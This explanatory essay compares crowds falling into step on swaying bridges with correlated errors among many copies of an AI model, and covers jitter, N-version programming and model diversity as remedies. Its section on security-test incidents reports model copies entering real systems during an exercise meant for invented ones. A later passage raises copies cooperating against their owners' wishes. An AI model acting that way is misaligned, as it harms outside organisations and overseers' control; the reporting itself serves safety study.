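They tested the formula in three computer models, adding walkers to a bridge one at a time. In one model, the walkers could change where they put their feet but not when, so they could never fall into step. In another they could adjust their timing slightly, and in the third they had a strong tendency to synchronise. In all three, the sway began to grow rapidly when there were about enough walkers to cancel out the bridge's damping. In the two models where walkers could fall into step, they did so after the sway had begun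 to grow.

Belykh and colleagues found nearly thirty real bridges that had swayed under walkers, but little direct evidence that the walkers were in step. The most definite estimate was that about 20 per cent of a crowd moved in time with the deck. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, instruments recorded two sideways motions at once, at 0.53 and 0.77 cycles a second, and neither matched the crowd's average walking rate. A crowd walking in step with one motion could not also have been in step with the other.

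Walkers can also reduce a bridge's sway at certain combinations of walking rate and natural frequency. The result depends on how people choose where to put their feet, and the evidence on this is limited. The models also leave out any direct influence of one walker on another, which could matter in a dense crowd or a military column. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016), an earlier study of the third model, concluded that people had to fall into step for a large sway to develop, but that this was probably not how the sway began. That study kept the crowd size fixed in each run. The later study added people gradually, as engineers had done in the London tests, so it could show whether the sway began before or after people fell into step.

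### The commission's inference at Angers

The commission reasoned that because the swaying had grown as the soldiers advanced, they must have fallen into step with it. If Belykh and colleagues are right, this doesn't follow, because several hundred men trying to keep their balance could have increased the sway while each kept his own timing.

The London measurements give a rough idea of how many men this would take. Each walker pushed sideways with about 300 newtons for every metre per second of the deck's sideways speed. From this, Dallard and colleagues derived a critical number of 8πζfM/k, where ζ is the damping ratio, f is the sideways natural frequency, k is the figure of 300, and M is the effective mass of the swaying deck, about half its total mass in a simple sway. The mass of the bridge at Angers is unknown, but if it weighed as much per square metre as the one at Broughton, its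 total was about 130 tonnes. Assuming a sideways frequency of 0.7 cycles a second, the critical number is about 75 people if the damping was 2 per cent and about 190 if it was 5 per cent, both fewer than the 487 people on the bridge.

The margin is wide enough to make this mechanism a serious possibility, but the calculation can't establish what happened, because the real frequency and damping could have been quite different and the figure of 300 comes from civilians on a much heavier bridge. The wind was already moving the deck, so even fewer soldiers than the critical number could have increased the sway. Half the critical number would have removed half the damping and so roughly doubled any sway the wind was driving at the natural frequency.

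Some evidence also suggests that people lose a common step when the sway becomes violent. On a lively footbridge in Japan, Nakamura found that pedestrians stepped in time with the deck until its movement reached 45 millimetres, when walking became much harder. He judged that at 70 millimetres people would feel unsafe and stop walking. The survivors at Angers described staggering and falling, so their bridge may well have passed this point. *The Kinematics and Kinetics of Pedestrians on a Laterally Swaying Footbridge* describes an experiment by Claff, Williams and Blakeborough with movements of up to 125 millimetres, on a 7-metre bridge swaying at 0.67 cycles a second. People crossed at their own pace, and they placed their feet in response to the deck's motion. A row of soldiers doing this would have lurched together even if their feet landed at different times.

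The commission could still have been partly right, because some of the men could have fallen into step after the sway had started to grow and before it became too violent. If a fifth of them did, as in the best modern estimate, their combined sideways push would have been more than four times that of the whole battalion stepping at random. Belykh and colleagues list Angers among the bridges that swayed, but their only evidence of a common step is the commission's inference.

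A purely sideways swing of the deck would have added little to the pull on the cables. The sideways force acts at right angles to the weight, so the two combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. The London bridge reached a sideways acceleration of about a quarter of gravity, which would increase the total pull by 3 per cent. Tilting is more dangerous because it can shift weight from one cable to the other, and Angers had only one cable on each side. The survivors' accounts fit either motion. If the deck mostly swung without tilting, Renaud had even better reason to blame the rust than he realised.

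### Whether marching could break a sound bridge

When a whole deck bounces up and down, the pull on its chains rises in proportion to the deck's acceleration. An acceleration of half gravity raises the pull by half. In practice, marchers can increase the pull only so far, because they have to stay on their feet to keep pushing.

Half of gravity is a generous limit for walkers. People jumping together in one experiment were not bothered by an acceleration of 0.55 of gravity, but designers of footbridges commonly aim to stay below about a tenth of that. The list by Belykh and colleagues includes an acceleration of 13.9 metres per second squared, about 1.4 times gravity, for nine people walking in step on an iron bridge at Cragside, in northern England. That number is probably wrong, because it is hard to see how anyone could have kept walking.

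By Drewry's figures, sixty men standing still on the Broughton bridge put 37 tons on each anchor bolt. If the deck had bounced with half the acceleration of gravity, the load would have risen to about 55 tons, still below the 69 tons a good bolt of that size could hold. Reaching 69 tons would have taken nearly nine-tenths of the acceleration of gravity. The men would have been clinging to the railings on a deck moving that violently, but they were whistling, so Drewry's estimate that their steps added about 30 tons was almost certainly too high.

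A sound bridge would have had much more spare strength. A full crowd at Broughton would have put 97 tons on each bolt, so a bridge just strong enough to hold that crowd could also have survived sixty men bouncing it at half the acceleration of gravity. Drewry wanted a safety factor of nearly four on top of that. The limit on the bouncing doesn't depend on the damping or on how closely the cadence matches the deck's natural frequency, since the marchers lose their footing at the same acceleration regardless. Marching alone is therefore very unlikely to have broken a well-made suspension bridge of the period that could safely carry a packed crowd.

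Some bridges of the time could not carry a crowd. Živanović and colleagues recount an older case from Robert Stevenson's 1821 article, about a bridge for pedestrians and horses led on foot. Three or four people, amused by the bridge's vibration, tried to increase it, and one of the chains broke. Nobody recorded how strong that chain was, but the story is physically plausible. People bouncing on the spot on a flexible platform can push with a force of about 0.7 times their weight. With an amplification of 25, four of them would load a bridge as much as seventy people standing still. A builder who had planned for a few travellers at a time might not have allowed for that.

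The limit on what marchers can do to a bridge also applies only to a single crossing, so a bridge that a garrison marched over every week could still have failed from fatigue.

Soldiers stop adding to a bridge's motion once the deck shakes too hard for them to stand, but wind can keep pushing it beyond that point.

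## Many copies of one AI model: what they share and how alike they act

Copies of an AI model start out the same, whereas soldiers need months of drill to step alike. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine how it responds to an input. They can then load those weights on as many machines as they can pay for. Each running instance is a copy, with the same weights as the others but its own inputs, such as one user's question or one part of a program to write. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for an exact copy, which must also have the same numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Two companies that build products on one model will usually write different instructions, so one company's copies will not be exact copies of the other's.

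According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running on one internal model worked at the same time in the group that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. An agent is a copy of the model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a program for running code. The group had more than 20 times as many agents as there were people on the bridge at Angers. The agents found the answer in 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages in that time.

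*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) argues that relying on a few similar models is a risk in itself. The most capable models cost so much to train that only a few well-funded developers can make them. Many AI agents will therefore probably run on a small number of similar models and share those models' failures, security weaknesses and biases. The argument shows that copies can fail together, but not how often they do or how many fail at once.

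### Three routes to lockstep

Copies are in lockstep when many of them take the same action, or make the same error, at the same time. This can be caused by a common signal, a common disposition or feedback through something they share.

A common signal reaches all the copies from outside, as the whistled tune reached the riflemen at Broughton. For AI copies, it may be an instruction that a company places at the start of every conversation, a scheduled start time or an update. For example, OpenAI gave whole groups of its agents the same version of the problem, and it moved the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available partway through. A common signal also works on actors that are otherwise quite different. A thousand unrelated programs will all start at midnight if their owners schedule them to.

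Copies with a common disposition respond to the same input in the same way, even if nobody has told them what to do. The commission at Angers suggested that the soldiers had done something similar, each stepping with the bridge's sway by instinct. Copies of a model share a disposition more completely than soldiers do, because the same weights process every input. The same document may mislead two copies that are in different countries and have no contact with each other.

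Feedback requires something that the members of a group both affect and respond to. For the soldiers, this was the bridge deck. For AI copies, it could be a market whose price they watch and move, a code repository (a shared store of a program's files) that they read and edit, or a server they all call. If the server slows down and every copy resends its request, the extra requests slow it further.

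These routes can reinforce one another, as the men's instinct and the deck's movement did in the commission's account. But they leave different evidence, because lockstep from a shared signal should end when the signal does, while a shared disposition can produce it again whenever the copies meet the same input.

### How similar a model's answers are

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word or part of a word, and the software then picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. Copies with the same input can therefore give different answers, and researchers can measure how much the answers vary by asking one model the same question many times.

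Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave each of 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, 50 times each, with settings that allow plenty of variety. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

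That comparison makes the repetition look greater than it is, because answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of them also scored above 0.8. The answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after allowing for this overlap. The example that Jiang and colleagues featured, a metaphor about time, also produced the least varied answers of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, measured by repetition within each model. Neither study collected answers from people, so it isn't clear whether 50 people would have repeated themselves less.

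Shared errors matter more for safety than shared phrasing, and measuring them requires questions with right answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) used questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models, with each model answering each question hundreds of times. They measured how many powers of ten each answer was off by, then split this error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to that question and a part specific to each answer. In the median model, the shared part accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in error, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.91 between the errors of two copies.

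The answers of a model's copies therefore clustered closely around the same wrong number. In the median model, the average of thirty copies' answers had an error only 1.7 per cent smaller than that of a single copy. If the copies' errors had been independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent. Raising the temperature changed a team's error by about 1 per cent at most.

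The copies' errors were correlated because all the copies erred in the same direction on each question, as they would with a common disposition, and not because they influenced one another. On any single question, the leftover errors of two copies were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. The overall correlation also depends on how much the answers scatter, so a model that gave more scattered answers would have a lower correlation even if its copies shared just as much error. All 15 models were small by current standards.

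The same pattern is more pronounced in stronger models. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. The models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred which of two conventions each player used to interpret hints. The results below are for players who had already received a hint and so had shown some evidence of their convention.

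| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three wrong if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| Independent observers that three copies were worth | 1.64 | 1.11 |

A single copy of Opus 5.5 was wrong about a third as often as a single copy of GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong more than half as often as three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. Most of Opus 5.5's errors were shared by every copy. When one of its answers about a player was wrong, the other three in the sample were all wrong 78 per cent of the time. More reasoning didn't help. At the highest effort setting, Opus 5.5 produced 13 times as much text per answer, but three copies were still equivalent to only 1.10 independent observers.

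Some of the shared answers had no basis in the game. When a player had received no hint, most copies named the convention that the instructions listed first, whereas independent guesses would have split roughly evenly.

People share errors too, because some questions are hard for everyone. Beaumaster and Schrater checked data on people labelling small photographs, judging emotions in video clips and forecasting events. Three people were all wrong about a photograph 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and 2.7 times as often for the clips and the forecasts. Any group facing the same hard cases would therefore show some of the agreement seen among copies. Forecasters were more likely to be wrong together if they could see one another's predictions, but not if they had received the same training.

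### What a thousand copies are worth

People often consult several copies of a model in the hope that their errors will cancel. How far they cancel depends on the correlation. Suppose that N copies each estimate a quantity, that their errors all have the same variance σ² (a measure of spread), and that the average correlation between two copies' errors is ρ. The variance of their average answer is

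σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of M independent copies would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent copies that the N copies are worth:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10.

| Average correlation | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
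| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Any number of copies is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones. The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for samples whose members resemble one another. It also holds for answers that are either right or wrong. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same factor for the share of copies that answer correctly, and concludes that adding copies doesn't by itself make a majority vote reliable.

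The factor 1 + (N − 1)ρ also appears in the combined push of a column of men on a bridge, where pushes that cancel one another protect the structure. People use several copies of a model to check or average one another's work because the copies' errors can cancel too, but correlation between their errors removes most of that cancelling.

In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) tested what happens when someone ignores the correlation. Copies of a small model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue. Bara combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true figure 95 per cent of the time. The range contained it 94 per cent of the time with one report, but only 26 per cent of the time with 32 reports on the same memo, because each extra report narrowed the range but added little new information.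 With 16 reports, the range contained the true figure 40 per cent of the time when they were all on one memo and 93 per cent of the time when each was on a separate memo.

The experiment also shows how a common signal and a common disposition combine. Each memo was slightly wrong about the company, and every copy that read it took on the same error. This alone gave the estimates a correlation of 0.33. The copies also tended to misread a memo in the same way, with a correlation of about 0.72 between their reading errors. Putting both into Bara's formula gives a total correlation of about 0.81, at which 32 reports are worth 1.2 independent ones. If the copies' reading errors had been independent, the 32 reports would have been worth nearly three.

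The formula applies to averages and votes, so it does not mean that OpenAI's 10,000 agents did the work of ten. A search for a proof succeeds as soon as one agent finds it, so a copy that tries a new idea helps even if it shares all the others' biases. OpenAI gave some groups versions of the problem that required a proof and others versions that required a disproof, and encouraged the groups to explore different approaches.

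For a mistake that each copy either makes or doesn't, the correlation between copies measures how strongly the mistakes cluster. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1 per cent chance of making a certain mistake. If the copies are independent and one makes it, about ten others will too, on average. If the correlation is 0.1, about 109 others will. The total number of mistakes over time is the same in both cases, but correlated copies make them on fewer occasions and more at a time.

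### Copies that share a game, a conversation or a market

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that two copies of a model tend to settle on the same obvious choice, which helps in games that reward matching but hurts in games where the players need to take different roles. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a "symmetry trap" in tasks where each copy needs a different target. The copies all reason their way to the same target, collide, revise their choice in the same way and collide again.

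Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied this problem with the Minority Game. In each round, players choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Everyone can see which side won recent rounds, so past choices affect later ones. Chong and colleagues mixed copies of a stronger and a weaker Gemini model in groups of 11. A single copy of the stronger model had a small advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than the weaker model's copies, apparently because they crowded onto the same side.

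This was a small pilot, but its result fits an earlier experiment that the paper cites, in which Ballestero and colleagues paired each of 16 models with a copy of itself. When the game rewarded the copies for choosing differently, they still made the same choice 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people.

Random choice can keep copies of a model from all acting alike, but only if they leave the choice to chance. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) considers agents that share a limited resource. The risk of overload stays predictable if each agent chooses independently at random, with the same probability. But if the agents all reason similarly from the same past results, their choices become correlated and overloads grow more likely.

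Conversation can also make copies more alike. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of copies debate their estimates for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93 per cent, but the error common to the team hardly changed. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports that agents were often more likely to be right or wrong together when they debated or passed answers along a chain than when they answered separately. The correlations were much stronger on tests of trivia and common misconceptions than on arithmetic, so no single figure can describe how alike a model's copies are on every task.

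Markets combine all three routes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside others who bought and sold at random. The copies could see an accurate signal of the asset's value. As they replaced more of the random traders, the price followed that value more closely, so acting alike was useful. Ross and colleagues then showed every copy the same comments in each round, all claiming that the signal was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When copies made up the whole market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline.

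The comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so the result may reflect the copies following that instruction as much as a shared fault in reasoning. Either way, the copies' uniform behaviour kept the price accurate when their information was good, but pushed it away from the true value when the information was bad.

It is uncertain how far these simulations apply to real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes mixed evidence on herding. In Federal Reserve experiments, AI agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. None of the studies in the survey measured herding among AI agents in a live market. Low herding would not rule out lockstep, since copies that ignore one another can still respond in the same way to the same news.

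### One misjudgement in several runs

Security tests that went wrong provide some evidence from outside such simulations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed about 141,000 test runs and described the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, a copy entered real computer systems during an exercise meant to involve only invented ones. A faulty configuration had left these tests connected to the internet. Four of the six runs came from the same test, whose fictional target shared its name with a real website. All four copies treated the real organisation as the target.

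In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic found no sign that copies had coordinated. The four runs therefore seem to reflect a common disposition, but the copies also had a common signal, since each received the same task, the same misleading name and the same false assurance that it had no internet access. To calculate how often copies make this mistake, we would also need to know how many took the same test and didn't make it.

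Anthropic also replayed runs, which amounts to starting new copies from the same position. In one of the other incidents, a copy had examined whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a simulation. When Anthropic replayed that stretch, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time. This is direct evidence that copies can make the same misjudgement without any contact with one another.

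The same incident also shows that copies with identical weights can judge the same evidence differently, depending on what input came before it. The original copy read only 31 per cent of the evidence it gathered as signs of a real system. When Anthropic showed that evidence to another copy one piece at a time, that copy read 66 per cent of it that way.

The original copy eventually recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. In July Anthropic had taken some encouragement from the copy's stopping, but the replays suggest that it stopped by luck. A single run can therefore be a poor guide to what other copies will do, even when most of them would act alike.

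### How far the comparison with the bridges holds

The security incidents and the bridge collapses both involved a hidden defect: the bolt at Broughton, the rusted cables at Angers, and in the tests an internet connection that should have been closed. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The copies' misjudgement was real, but it led to harm only because of this fault in their surroundings. Nobody noticed the open connection for months, just as nobody had noticed the rust at Angers.

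The comparison also holds for how small actions add up. One soldier's step did no harm by itself, and neither would one copy's request to a server or one small trade. The combined effect depends on how closely the actions coincide, and the same mathematics describes soldiers and copies. Engineers calculated how many walkers would set the London Millennium Bridge swaying, and some simulations estimate a similar threshold for AI agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) feeds measured decisions from language models into a simulated market to find the number of agents at which their correlation causes a crash.

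Resonance is a much weaker parallel. It requires repeated pushes at the right rate and takes time to build, so the soldiers can feel it and stop. Copies of a model can do harm with a single simultaneous error. If 10,000 copies delete the wrong file at the same moment, nobody can notice the first few deletions in time to stop the rest. Repetition matters for AI mainly where there is feedback, as when copies keep resending the same requests to a slow server.

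The 1845 collapse at Great Yarmouth matches the single error more closely than Broughton or Angers does. The crowd was not walking in step, but a clown on the river drew everyone to the same side of the bridge. People with a common disposition responded to a common signal, and one such response was enough to cause the collapse.

Marchers also have to stay on their feet, so they can't keep marching if the bridge moves too much. Copies have no such limit, and in this respect they are more like the wind at Angers. A copy may keep acting while a market falls or a database fills with errors, until it finishes its task or someone stops it.

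Numerical errors can cancel when some estimates are too high and others too low, as the pushes of men walking out of step do. Many other mistakes can't cancel: an applicant wrongly refused a loan by one copy isn't helped when another copy wrongly grants a loan to someone else. Making the copies independent would spread such mistakes out without reducing their total, just as breaking step changes when the soldiers' feet land but not how much the men weigh.

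The largest difference is that soldiers in a column all do the same thing, while copies of a model usually don't. One copy may be translating a letter while another corrects a spreadsheet, so in ordinary use their errors may be largely unrelated. The experiments that found correlations of 0.7 or 0.9 gave all the copies the same question, which may be rare in practice. But the average correlation over a month of ordinary work could be close to zero even if every copy received the same faulty update during one hour of it. Similarly, years of scattered foot traffic on a bridge reveal little about how it will respond to a marching column.

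### The case for identical copies

If copies respond alike, thirty of them make a poor committee, but a developer can study one or a few to learn what the rest will probably get wrong. Anthropic could replay its incidents hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, because new copies with the same weights stood in for the original. Nobody could send the battalion at Angers back across the bridge to see whether it would fall into step again.

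Shared errors can even reduce the number of failures. Beaumaster and Schrater consider two judgements that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If a job fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4 per cent of the time with independent errors and 20 per cent with fully shared errors. If it fails when either is wrong, it fails 36 per cent of the time with independent errors and 20 per cent with fully shared errors. Similarity therefore makes failure more likely when copies back one another up, but may make it less likely when each copy does an essential part of one job.

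Exact copies may also find it easier to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* studies agents that treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. An exact copy that reasons this way expects the others to cheat if it cheats, so it has a reason to choose whatever works best when all the copies choose it. The same reasoning could help copies cooperate in ways their owners don't want.

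The strongest advantage is that developers can correct every copy at once. An army has to retrain each soldier, but a company can replace the weights behind all its copies in one update, as OpenAI did for its agents mid-run. Such corrections can work. In a simulated version of one of the security incidents, the Claude model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

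A bad correction reaches every copy just as quickly, and a good one may have harmful effects that nobody has tested for. Anthropic also placed its newer models at key moments in three of the recorded incidents. They generally backed off more often than the original models, but in one incident, one of the newer models backed off less often. An update to that model would have changed all the copies together, making them safer in most of the situations tested and more dangerous in one.

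French bridge builders had a similar experience with the lime around their cables, though the correction spread more slowly. Because they had used one method everywhere, engineers learned from the investigation at Angers where else to look. By then, hundreds of bridges probably had the same hidden weakness, caused by the lime that was supposed to protect them.

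## Ways to keep AI copies out of step

Computer engineers had to deal with machines falling into step long before anyone ran copies of an AI model. In 1988 Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson, of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, noticed that the routers on a laboratory network, which pass data between its parts, were all sending messages at the same moment. Each router sent the others an update on its routes every two minutes. The routers had fallen into step within hours of restarting after a failure, although they weren't programmed to. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) explains how this could happen and how much randomness it takes to prevent it.

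### How the routers fell into step

In their model, each router waits for its timer to run out, takes 0.11 seconds to prepare and send its message, and then resets the timer. If another router's message arrives before the reset, the router must first take another 0.11 seconds to process it. If router B's timer runs out while router A is still busy with its own message, both routers have two messages to handle, and both finish 0.22 seconds after A began. They then reset their timers together, so they will probably send together next time.

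Other routers then join the pair. A group of five has five messages to process, so its cycle is about 0.44 seconds longer than a single router's. The group sends a little later in each round until it reaches the time when another router sends, and that router joins it. Bigger groups have longer cycles, so they drift faster and absorb the remaining routers sooner. Each router's message delays the others and so changes when they send, which is the kind of feedback a swaying deck produces.

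Small random variations in the timers work against synchronization. If one router's timer runs out more than 0.11 seconds before the rest of its group's, that router resets its timer before their messages arrive and leaves the group. Floyd and Jacobson simulated 20 routers whose timers varied by up to 0.1 seconds either way, and within about a day all 20 were sending together. In a second run with the same settings but different random numbers, groups of up to five formed and broke up, and the routers as a whole stayed out of step.

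Adding a single router can take a network from almost never in step to almost always in step. In a mathematical analysis, this happened at about 9 routers when the timers varied by up to 0.11 seconds, and at about 22 when they varied by up to 0.3. The analysis was too simplified to predict the exact number for a real network, but it means that a network can stay out of step in a test with a few routers and still synchronise when a few more are added.

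Preventing this took more randomness than the engineers expected. Routers on the network at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto needed 0.3 seconds to process an update, and Floyd and Jacobson calculated that the routers' timers would have to vary by at least a second. They recommended varying the timers by at least ten times the processing time to break up synchronized groups quickly under a wide range of conditions. A simpler rule was to choose each waiting time at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal interval.

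It is less certain that synchronised routers did any harm. In May 1992 Floyd and Jacobson sent test messages from Berkeley to Harvard and MIT, and at least 3 per cent were lost at any time of day. In one run to MIT, the losses came every 90 seconds, when routers in New England stopped forwarding traffic to process large updates. During an audio broadcast that December, the network dropped 50 to 85 per cent of the sound data for several seconds at a time, every 30 seconds. Routing updates caused the losses in the MIT run and almost certainly those in the broadcast, but there was no direct evidence that the routers were in step, and one busy router can drop traffic by itself.

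### Random delays after a failure

Jitter is random variation that engineers deliberately add to a schedule. They now use it widely in programs that retry failed calls to a shared service. These programs usually use exponential backoff, waiting, say, one second before the first retry, two before the second and four before the third. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022), guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that this is not enough, because programs that failed together also back off together and so retry in clusters.

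*The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (2026), a post on the software blog tianpan.co, gives an example in which 100 workers send requests within a fifth of a second of each other. The service rejects them all. Each worker waits exactly one second, so all 100 try again within a fifth of a second of each other. If the service can take only 60 requests a minute, it rejects 40 of them again, and those 40 start their next wait together. The numbers are invented, so they show how such bunching works but not how often AI agents cause it.

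Jitter would spread these requests out. If each worker waited a random time of up to ten seconds, an average of two requests would arrive in any fifth of a second instead of 100. But all 100 would arrive within the same minute, so the service would still turn 40 away. For all of them to be served, the workers would have to spread their retries over more than 100 seconds. Because jitter doesn't increase a service's capacity, AWS's *Timeouts, retries and backoff with jitter* also recommends limiting the number of retries, so that some programs give up.

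Jitter takes only a few lines of code and makes the average wait a little longer. According to a 2023 note on Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015), most of AWS's software development kits now support it. Jitter suits lockstep caused by a common signal, such as a scheduled start time, or by feedback through a busy server. It also helps in a case where removing the feedback would not. Floyd and Jacobson pointed out that if routers used timers that ignored one another's messages, routers that restarted together after a power cut would stay in step indefinitely.

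Each copy's random numbers have to be independent of the other copies'. Programs generate these numbers from a starting number called a seed, and copies that start from the same seed may all choose the same delay.

Jitter can't correct a shared mistake, but it can give someone time to stop it. Suppose 10,000 copies have each wrongly decided to delete a file at midnight, and jitter spreads the deletions over an hour. After one minute, about 167 files are gone. If someone notices by then and can stop the rest, more than 98 per cent of the files survive. If nobody is watching, all 10,000 are gone by one o'clock.

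### Programs written by people who worked apart

To prevent a shared mistake, some of the copies need to judge differently. Software engineers have tried something similar with human programmers, called N-version programming. Several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the separately written programs fail independently.

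Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before all 27 ran on the same million random cases.

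Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. By Knight and Leveson's formula, independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Others overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. The students apparently worked alone as instructed, but they all faced the same difficult geometry, which led many of them to the same errors. The commission at Angers had described something similar, in which soldiers were ordered to break step but the deck drew them back into it.

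Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The two had tested a single small program and concluded that the method might be less reliable than its theory predicted, not that it was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to agents running 23 models from several companies and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Geometry was again the main problem. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains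 them.

Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting removed errors peculiar to one program but left shared errors almost untouched. One very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two better programs could easily outvote it. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed, but the rest averaged about 416 failures each, roughly as many as a typical faulty program had alone.

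### How often different models err together

A company that wants its AI systems to judge differently can run models from several developers. Copies of one model can act in step because they share a disposition, which jitter doesn't change. Using different models works better the more their errors differ.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

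*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions, so they will seem alike even if their errors have nothing in common. Even after correction for this, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy.

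Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of that gap is legitimate, because a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but it shows that applying to 20 employers may do little to help someone the models rank low.

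More recent tests also found strong correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula for correlated copies, those three models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Nine copies of one model with a correlation of 0.9 would be worth about half that, so mixing models does help.

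Average correlations can also understate how often all the models fail together. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a calculation from the correlations between all the pairs had predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, but on that test neither voting nor picking the best model for each problem could have got more than 94.8 per cent right.

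Replacing a checker with a different model can even make things worse if the new one is less accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

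p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlations in this worked example come from measurements of pairs of models from the same family and from different families, but the error rates are illustrative. In every case, the first model wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false claims.

| Second model | Its error rate | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
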